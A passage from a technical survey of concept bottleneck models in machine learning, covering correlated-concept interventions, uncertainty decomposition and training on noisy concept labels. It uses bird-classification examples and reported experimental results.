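| SCBM, global covariance | 68.19% | 2.33% | 70.74% | 2.88% |
| SCBM, per-image covariance | 69.87% | 1.85% | 71.66% | 2.22% |

On CUB, the per-image SCBM classified about two percentage points more birds correctly than the hard CBM. Its lead over the concept embedding model was smaller than the variation between runs. The autoregressive model scored far below the 81.7% that Havasi and colleagues reported, but this comparison used a smaller image network and a linear class predictor.

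The improvement in calibration is clearer, since the model had the lowest calibration error on both image datasets. That error was measured against class-level labels on CUB and CLIP's judgements on CIFAR-10, so it doesn't establish that the probabilities match what the photographs show. On synthetic data, the autoregressive model was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 13.5% against 15.6%, even though the researchers had generated the concepts from Gaussian logits.

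The largest differences appeared when the researchers corrected concepts, starting with those whose probabilities were closest to 0.5. Concept and class accuracy rose much faster for SCBMs than for the other models, especially over the first few corrections. The autoregressive model matched or overtook SCBMs only when nearly all concepts had been corrected. SCBMs also did well on CIFAR-100 with 892 concepts. The comparison put concept embedding models at a disadvantage, because the researchers trained them without the random interventions normally used.

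The autoregressive model took 15 times as long as the other models to make predictions for the test birds, because it draws 112 concepts in sequence for every sample. An SCBM draws all its logits at once and was as fast as a hard CBM. However, its memory use grows with the square of the number of concepts. With 892 concepts, L has nearly 400,000 entries for each image.

A Gaussian also can't express every dependence that an autoregressive model can. Suppose a bird's wing has exactly one of four colours, each with a probability of 0.25. The lowest correlation that all pairs of four variables can share is −1/3. With logit variances of 1, confirming one colour under the 99% rule therefore lowers the probability of each of the others only to about 0.13, when it should fall to zero. An autoregressive model can learn to rule out the other three. Correcting the whole group of wing colours at once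 also avoids the problem.

### Adding the covariance to a finished model

*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues, 2025) adds the covariance to a trained CBM. The method freezes the model, uses its concept logits as the mean, and trains only a linear layer that predicts the covariance. Training this layer on CUB took 740 seconds, compared with 8,134 for a complete SCBM. Training the original CBM took 7,204 seconds, so the method saves much time only if a CBM is already available.

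With a global covariance, the extended model reached 68.4% class accuracy before any corrections, compared with 67.4% for the original CBM. The retrained global SCBM reached only 65.5%, although the global SCBM had slightly outperformed the plain CBM in the 2024 experiments. With per-image covariances, the extended model and the full SCBM both reached about 68.6%.

Hoffmann and colleagues summarise the effect of corrections using the area under the curve of class accuracy against the number of corrected concepts, scaled so that 1 is perfect. The CBM scored 0.955, the global SCBM 0.967 and the extended model 0.968. The full SCBM was still ahead over the first few corrections, which matter most in practice.

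A second version trains the covariance layer on corrected predictions. For every image, it repeatedly picks a random fifth of the concepts, sets them to their true values and computes the remaining loss. The area rose to 0.970, but training took 14,084 seconds, longer than training an SCBM from scratch.

Adding a covariance changes predictions even when nobody corrects any concepts, because the spread of the logits affects the average probability. Switching off the new layer restores the original behaviour exactly. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest this could matter for a medical model that a regulator has already approved.

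They also compared four rules for setting the inserted logit, and none was best overall. Besides the percentile and confidence-region rules, they tried setting the concept's probability to 0.05 or 0.95, or almost to 0 or 1. The extreme setting was often best for class accuracy, while the confidence region was often better for concept accuracy. For a global SCBM with concepts corrected in random order, the area under the class-accuracy curve was 0.909 with the extreme values and 0.839 with 0.05 and 0.95. This is probably because the model already gives many absent concepts a probability below 0.05, so confirming their absence raises that probability and shifts related concepts the wrong way. These results come only from CUB.

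### Unnamed variables beside the concepts

An SCBM can use only the concepts on its list, which is a serious limitation when the list is short. Havasi and colleagues had already added unnamed binary variables that the model learns. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* puts such *residual* variables into the same Gaussian as the concepts, so when a person corrects a concept, conditioning updates the residual variables along with the other concepts.

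With the CUB list cut from 112 concepts to 22, class accuracy was 49.0% for an SCBM, 64.8% for a concept embedding model and 68.2% for the new model with 20 residual variables. On AwA2 with nine of its 85 concepts, the SCBM reached 68.4% and the residual model 91.8%. A linear classifier given the true values of the nine concepts reached only 76.2%, so the residual variables must be supplying information that the concepts lack. With the full lists, the residual model's gains were below one percentage point.

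The unnamed residual variables can let the model predict the class without relying on the concepts a person corrects. To prevent this, training includes a further loss that penalises a wrong class after all concepts are set to their true values and the residual variables are updated by conditioning. In one test with 500 residual variables, correcting concepts hardly changed class accuracy without this loss, but with it accuracy rose about as much as it did with 20 variables. On the short CUB list, the default model passed 90% accuracy once every concept was correct.

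It is less clear how much the shared Gaussian contributes, because the comparisons vary the loss and the number of residual variables but not the covariance between residuals and concepts. The paper acknowledges that this covariance may be weak, since a concept and a residual variable can vary together across photographs through their means alone. Little joint uncertainty may remain once the photograph is given, in which case conditioning changes almost nothing.

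This caveat applies to named concepts too. The covariance between yellow crown and yellow breast for one image describes how the model's remaining uncertainty about one is related to its remaining uncertainty about the other, given what the image shows, rather than how often the two occur together in the dataset.

### Evidence, not cause

The model learns these links from labels that occur together, so they don't show that one concept causes another. For example, a bird's yellow breast doesn't make its crown yellow, since both colors depend on the species. Havasi and colleagues make the same point about their autoregressive model, which they offer for correcting predictions, not for working out what would have happened if a concept had been different.

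In *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, Chen and Zhao (2026) argue that corrections should follow causal relations instead. Their model requires a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects. An intervention cuts the arrows into the corrected variable, so only its effects change. In their example, knowing that a patient smokes should raise the probability of lung cancer.

The two approaches disagree when inferring a cause from its effect. Conditioning on lung cancer raises the probability that a patient smokes, but a causal intervention leaves it unchanged, because giving someone cancer wouldn't make her a smoker. A radiologist who corrects a misread scan or a birder who corrects a colour is reporting a fact about the patient or the bird, so conditioning is the right operation, even though the field calls the correction an "intervention". A causal graph is needed to predict what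 would happen if someone changed the concept itself.

The causal version is also hard to compute for a given image, because it depends on how the image would have looked after the change. Chen and Zhao approximate it by combining the network's predictions with the graph's. Their model performed about as well as five others on familiar images and clearly better on distorted or otherwise unfamiliar ones, where the network's own predictions are least reliable.

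### Wrong corrections and unusual birds

A mistaken correction affects only one concept in an ordinary CBM, but in an SCBM it also affects related concepts and makes the model more certain of them. The variance of the second logit in the example falls from 1 to 0.36 whether the birder's answer is right or wrong, because the formula for the new covariance doesn't contain the answer. The SCBM paper lists user uncertainty as an open problem.

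The damage from a mistake depends on how the model represents the other concepts. Suppose the crown is plainly yellow and its logit has a mean of 3, but the birder wrongly enters that the main colour isn't yellow. With a correlation of 0.8 and the 99% rule, the crown's mean logit falls by 2.06 standard deviations. A per-image covariance can give a clearly visible crown a small standard deviation, such as 0.2, and the probability of a yellow crown then falls only from 0.95 to 0.93. A global covariance has to use the same standard deviation for visible and hidden crowns. If it is 1, the probability falls from 0.93 to about 0.71.

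Hidden parts are a likely source of such mistakes. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), Shin, Jo and colleagues took CUB photographs for which a model had predicted every concept correctly, then intervened on the concepts, setting those of hidden parts to 0. The class error rose to more than seven times its original value. With a joint distribution, which they didn't test, each false zero could also distort the predicted concepts of visible parts.

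Correct answers can also mislead the model. A Wilson's warbler is yellow with a black cap. If the cap is hidden and a birder correctly enters yellow as the main colour, an SCBM may raise its estimate for a yellow crown, which is reasonable for yellow birds in general but wrong for this one. The model has even less information about individuals that differ from their own species, because CUB's class-level labels don't represent such birds.

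One result from the residual experiments may reflect this kind of error. On the full AwA2 list, the first few corrections slightly worsened the concept predictions of both the SCBM and the residual model, although all the answers agreed with the labels. However, the experiments used the percentile rule, which can also shift predictions for related concepts in the wrong direction.

Average intervention curves can hide such cases, because gains on most images outweigh losses on a few. *When Lower Harm Misleads* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures two quantities for each set of corrections: the average increase in class loss where the corrections make the prediction worse, and the average decrease where they help. The paper applies these measures to other kinds of concept model. Applying them to an SCBM with and without the covariance would show how often spreading a correction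 to other concepts does harm.

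## Telling an ambiguous image from an unsure model

A probability of 0.5 for "grey legs" can reflect aleatoric uncertainty, as when leaves hide the legs of a common bird, or epistemic uncertainty, as when the legs are visible but the bird is a juvenile of a kind rare in the training set. In the first case, the photograph should go to a person, who may know the bird or have another picture of it. In the second, the training set needs more labelled photographs of such juveniles. A reader who sees only the 0.5 can't tell which of these to do.

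### Evidence for and against a concept

Gao, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Evidential Concept Embedding Models*, replace each concept's probability with a Beta distribution over that probability. A Beta distribution has two parameters, α and β, and its density is proportional to

p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1),

where p is a possible value of the probability that the concept is present. The mean is α/(α + β), and the variance is αβ/[(α + β)²(α + β + 1)].

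The parameters work like counts that start at Beta(1, 1), which stands for no evidence. Each observation of the concept adds 1 to α, and each observation of its absence adds 1 to β. Beta(2, 2) stands for one observation of each kind, and Beta(50, 50) for 49 of each. Both have a mean of 0.5, but their variances are 0.05 and about 0.0025. One more observation of the concept would raise the mean of Beta(2, 2) to 0.6, but that of Beta(50, 50) only to 0.505. On this reading, Beta(2, 2) suits the unfamiliar juvenile. Beta(50, 50) suits the hidden legs of the common bird, if the model has seen many similar photographs and half of those birds had grey legs.

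The model, evi-CEM, keeps the "present" and "absent" vectors of a concept embedding model. Two linear layers read both vectors and output α and β, both at least 1. The class predictor again receives a mixture of the two vectors, now weighted by the mean of the Beta distribution, so Beta(2, 2) and Beta(50, 50) mix them in the same proportions. The model outputs the amount of evidence separately, as an *uncertainty mass* u = 2/(α + β), which is 0.5 for Beta(2, 2) and 0.02 for Beta(50, 50).

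Gao and colleagues tested evi-CEM on skin disease, using 3,218 clinical photographs with dermatologists' labels for 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "erosion". Evi-CEM predicted the concepts clearly better than the other models, with an average AUC of 80.5%, compared with 74.6% for ProbCBM, 71.0% for a concept embedding model and 69.2% for an ordinary CBM. Its diagnoses were about as good as those of the ordinary CBM and the concept embedding model, with an AUC of 77.3%, compared with 76.4% and 78.6% respectively.

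The researchers attribute the better concept predictions to calibration, but the metrics they used (AUC, accuracy and F1) don't measure calibration. They also found that correcting concepts in order of u, highest first, improved the diagnosis faster than correcting them in random order, and they used u to find concepts that an automatic labeller gets wrong. None of these experiments compared ambiguous images with unfamiliar ones.

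### What the counts respond to

The training loss makes it doubtful that evi-CEM can separate the two cases. For a concept labelled "present", the loss is

ψ(α + β) − ψ(α) + ln β + (1 − β)/β,

where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The first two terms are the average of −ln p over the Beta distribution, so they reward high probabilities for a concept that is present. The last two terms grow with β and penalise evidence against the label. For a concept labelled "absent", α and β trade places.

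Suppose the training set contains many similar photographs with hidden legs, and half of them are labelled "grey". Averaged over the two labels, the loss is 3.63 for Beta(50, 50), 1.03 for Beta(2, 2) and 1.00 for Beta(1, 1). It is lowest, at 0.95, near Beta(1.3, 1.3), where u is 0.77. The minimum stays there however many such photographs there are. If all of them were labelled "grey", the loss would keep falling as α grew, so the model would output plenty of evidence. The counts therefore depend on how consistently similar images are labelled, and a high u can mean hidden legs as well as an unfamiliar bird.

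This fits the hypothesis in *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning* (Davies, Cerutti and colleagues, 2023) that the KL penalty in evidential training links aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. In evi-CEM, a KL term of this kind penalizes evidence against the label.

In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) analysed several related losses, though not the one in evi-CEM. They proved that these losses push each count towards a fixed target of 1 plus ν times the true frequency of the label, where the researcher chooses ν before training. For evenly split labels, the target is Beta(2, 2) if ν is 2 and Beta(50, 50) if ν is 98. The target doesn't depend on the amount of training data. When Shen and colleagues trained such models on more and more data, accuracy rose but the reported epistemic uncertainty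 hardly changed. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) also concludes, from both theory and experiments, that evidential methods don't represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully.

Evidence counts can still help detect images unlike those in the training set, and Shen and colleagues recommend them for that purpose. To measure epistemic uncertainty, they propose training several networks on different random subsets of the data, then training one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This takes more computation than the standard evidential methods, but it detected unfamiliar images better.

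### An interval from several concept heads

Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) also use the spread of several predictions in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*. Their model, CREDENCE, measures epistemic uncertainty by how much several concept predictors disagree, and aleatoric uncertainty by a separate output. All of the experiments use text, so they don't show whether the model works on photographs.

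A frozen language model turns a text into a vector. Five small trainable networks, called heads, then each predict every concept. The heads differ in capacity, in dropout rate and in how they combine the vectors of individual words. For each concept, the lowest and highest predictions form a *credal interval*, a range of probabilities instead of a single probability. A linear class predictor uses the average prediction, and the variance is the measure of epistemic uncertainty.

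For the bird, five heads might give "grey legs" probabilities of 0.45, 0.50, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.50. The interval is then 0.45 to 0.55 and the variance is 0.001. If the heads instead give 0.05, 0.95, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.90, the mean is still 0.50, but the interval is 0.05 to 0.95 and the variance is 0.145. Every head's prediction about the leg colour is uncertain in the first case, while most predictions in the second are confident but conflict with each other.

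The model can use the concept intervals to compute an interval for each class score. The lowest possible score uses the lower end of the interval for each concept with a positive weight and the upper end for each concept with a negative weight. Suppose the score for species A over species B is 4p − 2, where p is the probability of grey legs. The narrow interval puts A's probability between 0.45 and 0.55, and the wide one puts it between 0.14 and 0.86. With many concepts, the class interval can be wider than the range of scores from the individual heads, because the calculation may combine the lowest value for the crown from one head with the highest value for the legs from another.

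The separate ambiguity output learns to predict, for each concept, whether annotators were unable to settle on an answer. It needs no annotators at test time. On restaurant reviews labelled for food, service, ambiance and noise, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.785 with the share of annotators who answered "unknown". The best comparison method, an ensemble of five CBMs, reached 0.356. The variance between heads had a correlation of 0.287 with errors in the predicted sentiment, compared with 0.189 for the ensemble.

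Annotators label a concept "unknown" when a review doesn't mention it, much as they might for a body part hidden in an image, because there is no evidence to judge. They chose "unknown" for 76% of the noise labels, and the correlation was highest for that concept, at 0.83. Other kinds of disagreement were harder to predict. With the same language model, the correlation was 0.445 for hate speech and 0.198 for emotions. For emotions, the variance between heads was also almost unrelated to errors, with a correlation of 0.071.

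Mukherjee and colleagues sorted the restaurant reviews into four groups, splitting each measure at its median, and recommended a different action for each.

| Predicted ambiguity | Heads agree | Heads disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 78.8% correct; automate | 56.6% correct; collect training data |
| High | 85.7% correct; send to a person | 65.3% correct; decline to predict |

The model is most accurate on the group of reviews sent to a person. The researchers explain that it usually matches the majority of readers there, though a minority may reasonably disagree. Checking the reviews on which the heads disagree would be a better way to catch errors.

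The paper also reports that correcting the five most ambiguous concepts raised accuracy by 18.7 percentage points, compared with 6.4 points for the five with the highest variance. This difference is puzzling because the dataset has only four concepts, so either rule would correct all of them and should give the same result.

### Does disagreement measure ignorance?

A wide interval is supposed to show that the model lacks training data, but its width also depends on how the researchers built the heads. The average width was 0.078 with three heads, 0.112 with five and 0.195 with twenty. The interval runs from the lowest head's value to the highest, so adding a head can widen it but never narrow it. Varying the heads' settings matters even more. Five heads with identical settings gave a width of 0.023, about a fifth of the width with varied settings, although the training data were the same.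 The paper also lists a width of 0.034 for a single head, which is hard to explain because a single head's lowest and highest values are necessarily equal.

An interval of 0.4 to 0.6 can therefore mean different things in different models. Within one model, disagreement can still show which predictions are less reliable. Varied settings raised the correlation between disagreement and errors from 0.087 to 0.287, so the extra spread was not just noise. But ambiguous inputs can cause errors, as can missing training data. A more direct test of whether disagreement reflects missing data would add training examples of one unfamiliar kind and check whether the heads then disagree less on new examples of that kind. The paper's ablations vary the heads, the losses and the ambiguity labels, but not the amount of data.

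In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) trained five CBMs on CUB with the same architecture and different random seeds. For a photograph of a groove-billed ani, an all-black bird, the five models gave "grey legs" probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. The mean, 0.52, would look like mild doubt on its own. The models' combined prediction was a shiny cowbird, another dark species. Across the test set, correct classification was less likely when the models disagreed more about the species (rank correlation about −0.46).

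The networks that disagreed about the ani had the same architecture, so architecture can't explain the disagreement. The training data left the answer open enough that it depended on the random seed. But this doesn't show what would settle the question. When the legs are hidden, a network has to infer their colour from the rest of the bird, and if several dark species look alike, different networks may infer different colours. Hidden legs could therefore produce the same conflicting values as an unfamiliar bird.

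Heads that share a frozen network can also fail to disagree when they should. If the shared network gives the juvenile almost the same vector as a familiar adult, every head will predict the adult's leg colour. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, found a similar problem with images of faces. When they froze an image network and sampled different versions of only its final layer, the epistemic scores did not respond to unfamiliar images. The scores did respond when they trained five complete networks instead. Their frozen version differed from CREDENCE's varied heads, so the result suggests that CREDENCE could have the same problem but does not test whether it does.

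### How far the two kinds separate on photographs

Inoshita and Ueno split the uncertainty of several networks in a common way. The entropy of the average prediction is the total uncertainty, the average entropy of the individual predictions is the aleatoric part, and the difference between them is the epistemic part. For "grey legs", the total is 1 bit both for the heads with predictions between 0.45 and 0.55 and for those with predictions between 0.05 and 0.95. The aleatoric part is 0.997 bits for the first set and 0.502 for the second, whose epistemic part is therefore 0.498. For the ani's legs, the epistemic part is about 0.68 bits.

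The face dataset has ten votes per image on which of eight emotions it shows, so the researchers could compare both parts of the uncertainty with human disagreement. The rank correlation with disagreement was 0.657 for the aleatoric part and 0.586 for the epistemic part. At telling distorted images from normal ones, the epistemic part had an average AUC of 0.599 and the aleatoric part 0.587. Each part did better on the task it was meant for, but the difference in AUC is tiny.

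The split still had some practical use. The aim was to reject distorted images while keeping normal but ambiguous ones, which the system would report as ambiguous. When the epistemic score was used to reject 70% of the distorted images, only 18% of the ambiguous faces were kept, compared with 10% when using a single network's confidence.

The epistemic score also did worse than ordinary confidence when a patch covered the centre of the face. Inoshita and Ueno count this as a limitation because the patch makes the image unlike the training images. But the patch also hides evidence, much as leaves hide a bird's legs, so the image is both unfamiliar and ambiguous.

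In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) found even more overlap between the aleatoric and epistemic parts. They applied the same split to 12 methods on ImageNet, including evidential networks and several heads on a shared network. The two parts had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for every method. Some overlap is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

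Scores from two different methods were much less correlated, at 0.15. One method detects unfamiliar images by measuring how far an image's features lie from those of the training images, and the other is an ordinary classifier. The low correlation supports CREDENCE's approach of taking the two measures from different sources. However, the detector had trained on the same kind of distortion it had to detect, and its advantage over other methods disappeared when the distortion was stronger.

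Mukherjee and colleagues argue that their two measures can't become the same because they come from different parameters. But different parameters alone don't guarantee this, since both measures start from the same text vector and could rise on the same inputs.

### Learning ambiguity without several annotators

CREDENCE's high correlation with "unknown" answers depended on training with those answers. Without them, it fell from 0.785 to 0.356, the same as for the ensemble of CBMs. Much of the advantage over other methods therefore came from labels that those methods didn't use. One alternative recovered part of the loss by predicting an error size σ for each concept, using the loss

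(p − c)²/(2σ²) + ½ ln σ²,

where p is the predicted probability and c the label. A large σ reduces the cost of an error but increases the second term, so it pays only where errors are common. This version reached a correlation of 0.523. An unsupervised version based on entropy reached 0.412.

Single labels worked better in the study of faces. Inoshita and Ueno trained each of their five networks only on the most common vote for each image, and the aleatoric part of their uncertainty still had a correlation of 0.657 with human disagreement. A network trained on the full distribution of votes reached 0.671. Single labels can be enough when similar ambiguous images have different labels, because a network then does best by predicting intermediate probabilities.

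CUB's class-level labels lack this variation because they are the same for every photograph of a species. Hidden legs therefore do not make the label less predictable as long as the species is recognisable, and changing the loss cannot recover the missing information. However, an ambiguity output could be trained on the workers' original visibility marks and certainty ratings, even with one worker per photograph, or on probabilities that people state themselves.

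Disagreement among annotators is an imperfect measure of ambiguity. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) points out that people may also disagree because the relevant features are hard, though not impossible, to find. Two novices might disagree about a bird's eye-ring that an expert would spot at once. Conversely, five birders might all enter "grey" for hidden legs because they know the species. An output trained on disagreement would rate the first image as ambiguous and the second as clear.

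### Confident activations that don't track the concept

An activation can be wrong even when both the variance across heads and the ambiguity score are low. Suppose that all birds with grey legs in the training set also have a hooked beak, and every head has learned to detect "grey legs" from the beak. A new bird has the beak but visibly yellow legs. All heads give "grey legs" about 0.98, so the variance is close to zero, and the ambiguity score is low because nobody would hesitate over the colour.

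Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez designed a test to detect concept activations that have lost their meaning. They train several CBMs independently, then combine the concept predictor of one with the class predictor of another. If both models represent "grey legs" in the same way, the swap should reduce accuracy only slightly. If each has encoded class information in its own way, the class predictor can't use the other model's activations.

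The experiment varied λ, the weight of the concept labels in joint training, on images of coloured shapes with ten concepts and five classes. The table gives averages over five models.

| λ | Class accuracy, original pairs | Class accuracy after exchange | Concepts that match the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

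At the lowest λ, the models still classified almost every image correctly, but accuracy after the exchange was close to the 20% expected from guessing. The concept predictions were even worse than they look, because a model that marked every concept as absent would match 60% of the labels. Each image has one of three shapes, one of three colours, one of two sizes and one of two positions, so four of the ten concepts are always present.

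Comparing separately trained networks reveals this failure because each network tends to learn a different code. Heads trained together for one class predictor, as in CREDENCE, could learn the same code and therefore agree.

The researchers tried to prevent such codes by training one concept predictor with five class predictors at once, each with a random fifth of the concept activations switched off. They also penalised class predictors for relying on concepts with low accuracy or high disagreement. At λ = 0.1, these changes raised accuracy after the exchange from 26% to about 50%, but only 62% of the concept predictions matched the labels, barely more than if every concept had been marked absent. On CUB, the penalty lowered class accuracy from 71.4% to 69.2%.

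Ordinary joint models with λ = 1 passed the test easily on CUB. Class accuracy was 70.7% for the original pairs and 70.2% after the exchange, and 95.7% of the concept predictions matched the labels. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez conclude that concept detection on CUB is mostly reliable.

However, the test can't detect a shortcut that all the models share, such as recognising the species and outputting its listed attributes, because concept predictors that do this are fully interchangeable. By Saralajew and colleagues' argument, a match as high as 95.7% may itself be a sign of this shortcut. A more direct test would be to cover a bird's legs and check whether the activation for "grey legs" changes.

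## Training on wrong or uncertain concept labels

What a network can learn about a concept such as "grey legs" in birds depends on its training labels. A label may be wrong even though the image is clear, as when a tired annotator enters "grey" for yellow legs. It may also be a forced choice, as when leaves hide the legs but the dataset requires a 0 or a 1. A more careful annotator could correct the first kind of label, but when the legs are hidden, the photograph supports only "unknown" or a probability.

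### What cross-entropy does with each label

The usual concept loss, binary cross-entropy, treats both labels alike. If the model gives a concept probability p, the loss is −ln p for the label 1 and −ln(1 − p) for the label 0. Suppose 100 practically identical sharp photographs show grey legs, but 30 of them carry the label "not grey". The average loss is

−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.7. Now suppose that leaves hide the legs in 100 similar photographs, and that 70 of those birds have grey legs and correct labels. The best output is again 0.7. For the hidden legs this is the right probability. For the visible legs it makes a clear image look ambiguous.

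More generally, if workers flip each label with probability γ, the model that best fits the labels outputs q(1 − γ) + (1 − q)γ for a concept whose true probability is q. Someone who knew γ could recover q from this output, but γ usually can't be determined from the labels alone.

These outputs are the best fit only if the network can't tell the photographs apart. A large network can often memorise individual labels, including the wrong ones. It may then give a confident answer for a new bird based on which training photographs the bird resembles. If every photograph of a species has the same wrong label, as can happen on CUB, the network learns to predict that label confidently.

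When a part is hidden, an alternative is to leave its label blank and drop that concept from the loss for that image. *Federated Concept-Based Models* (2026) compares missing labels with wrong ones. On the ASIA dataset, removing 90% of the concept labels at random barely changed class accuracy and lowered concept accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points. Wrong labels did more harm overall, because they contradict the correct ones. But blanks for hidden legs would not be random. If every photograph with hidden legs is left out of the loss for leg concepts, the model is never trained to output a middling probability for them.

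### How random errors spread through the model

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the damage from wrong labels by corrupting the training data. They flipped each concept label independently with a fixed probability and replaced each class label with a random other class with the same probability. At a probability of 10%, about 11 of the 112 concept labels for each CUB photograph are wrong. The table shows their results on CUB for independent and joint training.

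| Labels corrupted | Concept accuracy, independent | Class accuracy, independent | Class accuracy, independent, after correcting every concept | Concept accuracy, joint | Class accuracy, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% | 92.4% | – |
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 98.4% | 85.9% | 75.2% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 95.7% | 78.4% | 69.2% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 89.4% | 67.6% | 59.8% |
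| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% | 57.3% | 50.1% |

With 20% of the labels corrupted, the independent model's concept accuracy falls by only about five points, but even that drop means about nine wrong concepts per bird instead of about four. Its class accuracy falls by 24 points.

Training on corrupted concept labels also makes the class predictor less accurate. Any errors that remain after a person has corrected every concept must come from this predictor. At 40% corruption, the model with all 112 concepts corrected has lower class accuracy than a model trained on clean labels has with no corrections. Models trained on corrupted labels also lost more accuracy than the clean model when the researchers entered a few wrong corrections.

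The joint model keeps much more of its class accuracy while its concept accuracy falls sharply. At 40%, it predicts the right species for half of the birds, although its concept predictions are not much better than coin tosses. Its activations must therefore leak information about the species. Anyone monitoring only class accuracy would prefer this model, even though its explanations are the least reliable.

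Concept embedding models and the autoregressive CBM had concept accuracies of about 87%, 79%, 70% and 60% at the four noise levels, close to the share of labels that the researchers had left intact. A network that copies the memorised label of the most similar training photograph would get similar scores, but so would a good network if some of the test labels were flipped too. These accuracies alone are therefore not enough to determine how much the models had learned.

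At 30% noise, class accuracy fell by 9.4 points on the animal dataset AwA2, compared with 51 points on CUB. Flipping labels only within groups such as wing colour gave broadly similar results to flipping them independently.

Wrong concept labels alone did almost as much damage as wrong concept and class labels together. Park and colleagues attribute the mild effect of wrong class labels to the linear class predictor, which has too little capacity to memorise them. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) supports this with an experiment on boards of handwritten digits, which are valid only if they satisfy every constraint. When 30% of the class labels were wrong, a CBM lost about 5 points of accuracy and an ordinary network lost about 20. A CBM with the validity rule built in lost no accuracy, because its class predictor didn't have to learn from those labels.

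### The concepts that suffer most

Park and colleagues call a concept *susceptible* if label noise lowers its accuracy by more than the average over all concepts. About 23% of the CUB concepts are susceptible. Some concepts must fall by more than the average, but the gap between the two groups was large. Susceptible concepts had an accuracy of 66.5% at 20% noise and 39.6% at 40% noise, while the others had 99.0% and 98.6%. A similar set of concepts was susceptible when the researchers repeated the label flips with other random seeds.

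In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that mattered most for the class, as measured by their weights in the class predictor, were all susceptible. Correcting a single highly susceptible concept raised class accuracy by around ten points at noise levels such as 20% and 30%, and correcting fewer than five was often enough to match the clean model.

Park and colleagues suspect that susceptible concepts have more ambiguous meanings. They also point to rarity. If a concept is present in one in ten of CUB's roughly 4,800 training images and 40% of its labels flip, about 288 images keep a correct "present" label and about 1,727 others gain a false one, so only about one "present" label in seven is correct.

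Rarity might also explain how accuracy can fall below 50%, which random guessing wouldn't produce. After the flips, the average label for this concept is 0.42. A network that can barely distinguish birds with the concept from birds without it will output about 0.42 for both, and so mark the concept absent. It will then be right about most birds that lack the concept and wrong about many that have it. However, Park and colleagues weighted the loss to offset rarity, which should weaken this effect.

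### Sharpness-aware training

The first remedy they tested changes how the network learns. *Sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM) looks for weights w that give a low loss even after a small disturbance ε:

min_w max_{‖ε‖ ≤ ρ} L(w + ε).

At each step, SAM computes the gradient of the loss and moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss fastest. It then computes a second gradient at that point and uses it to update the original weights. The idea is that memorising an isolated wrong label requires finely tuned weights, so a small change to the weights disrupts it but preserves patterns shared by many images. For a simplified two-layer model, Park and colleagues show that SAM acts like a penalty on large activations and large output weights.

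On CUB, SAM raised class accuracy from 74.3% to 79.0% with clean labels, from 50.3% to 54.2% at 20% noise, and from 4.0% to 5.0% at 40% noise. It also raised the accuracy of susceptible concepts by about four points at both noise levels. However, class accuracy fell by about 24 points between clean labels and 20% noise with or without SAM, so these figures suggest that SAM improves the model without making it less sensitive to wrong labels. On AwA2, by contrast, SAM reduced the drop at 20% noise from 4.1 to 2.0 points.

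### Does entropy find the damaged concepts?

The second remedy is to have a person correct a few concepts at test time. Susceptibility would be the best guide to which concepts to correct, but measuring it requires a model trained on clean labels. Park and colleagues instead correct the concepts with the highest entropy first.

At 20% noise, correcting five concepts in this order raised class accuracy from 50.3% to 71.2%, compared with 56.2% in random order. Ten corrections raised it to 82.0%, or 85.1% with SAM. At 40% noise, accuracy was only 12.4% even with ten corrections and SAM.

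The method assumes that entropy identifies susceptible concepts. Entropy increased with susceptibility within the susceptible group, but among other concepts there was no consistent relation on CUB and a slightly negative one on AwA2. At test time, nobody knows which group a concept belongs to.

Their theoretical argument is weaker than their experiments. They assume that every concept has about the same weight in the class predictor, which conflicts with their finding that susceptible concepts have the largest weights. They also assume that the effect of correcting a concept is proportional to its entropy, apart from random deviations. Their conclusion, that the two rankings agree as the deviations shrink, nearly restates this assumption. They acknowledge that the method needs well-calibrated uncertainty.

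Label noise can make entropy a poor way to tell visible concepts from hidden ones. If 40% of labels are flipped at random, the best-fitting output for a plainly visible concept is 0.6, which has an entropy of 0.97 bits, compared with 1 bit for a hidden concept at 0.5. Consistent label errors are even harder to find, because the network predicts them with high confidence.

A model may not need the correct value for a concept if another check shows that its current value is unreliable. *ReCBM*, which uses relations between concepts, tested this by reversing half of a model's concept predictions and then marking a growing share of the reversed values as unreliable. Concept and class accuracy both rose, even though the marked values stayed wrong, because the model relied more on the remaining concepts.

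### Concept Preference Optimization

*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* replaces cross-entropy with another loss, Concept Preference Optimization (CPO). The paper adapts it from a method for training language models on pairs of answers of which people prefer one. For each image, the model draws its own concept values c′ from its predicted probabilities, and training treats the dataset's labels c as preferable to c′. In the standard version, the loss is

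−log σ(log π(c | x) − log π(c′ | x)),

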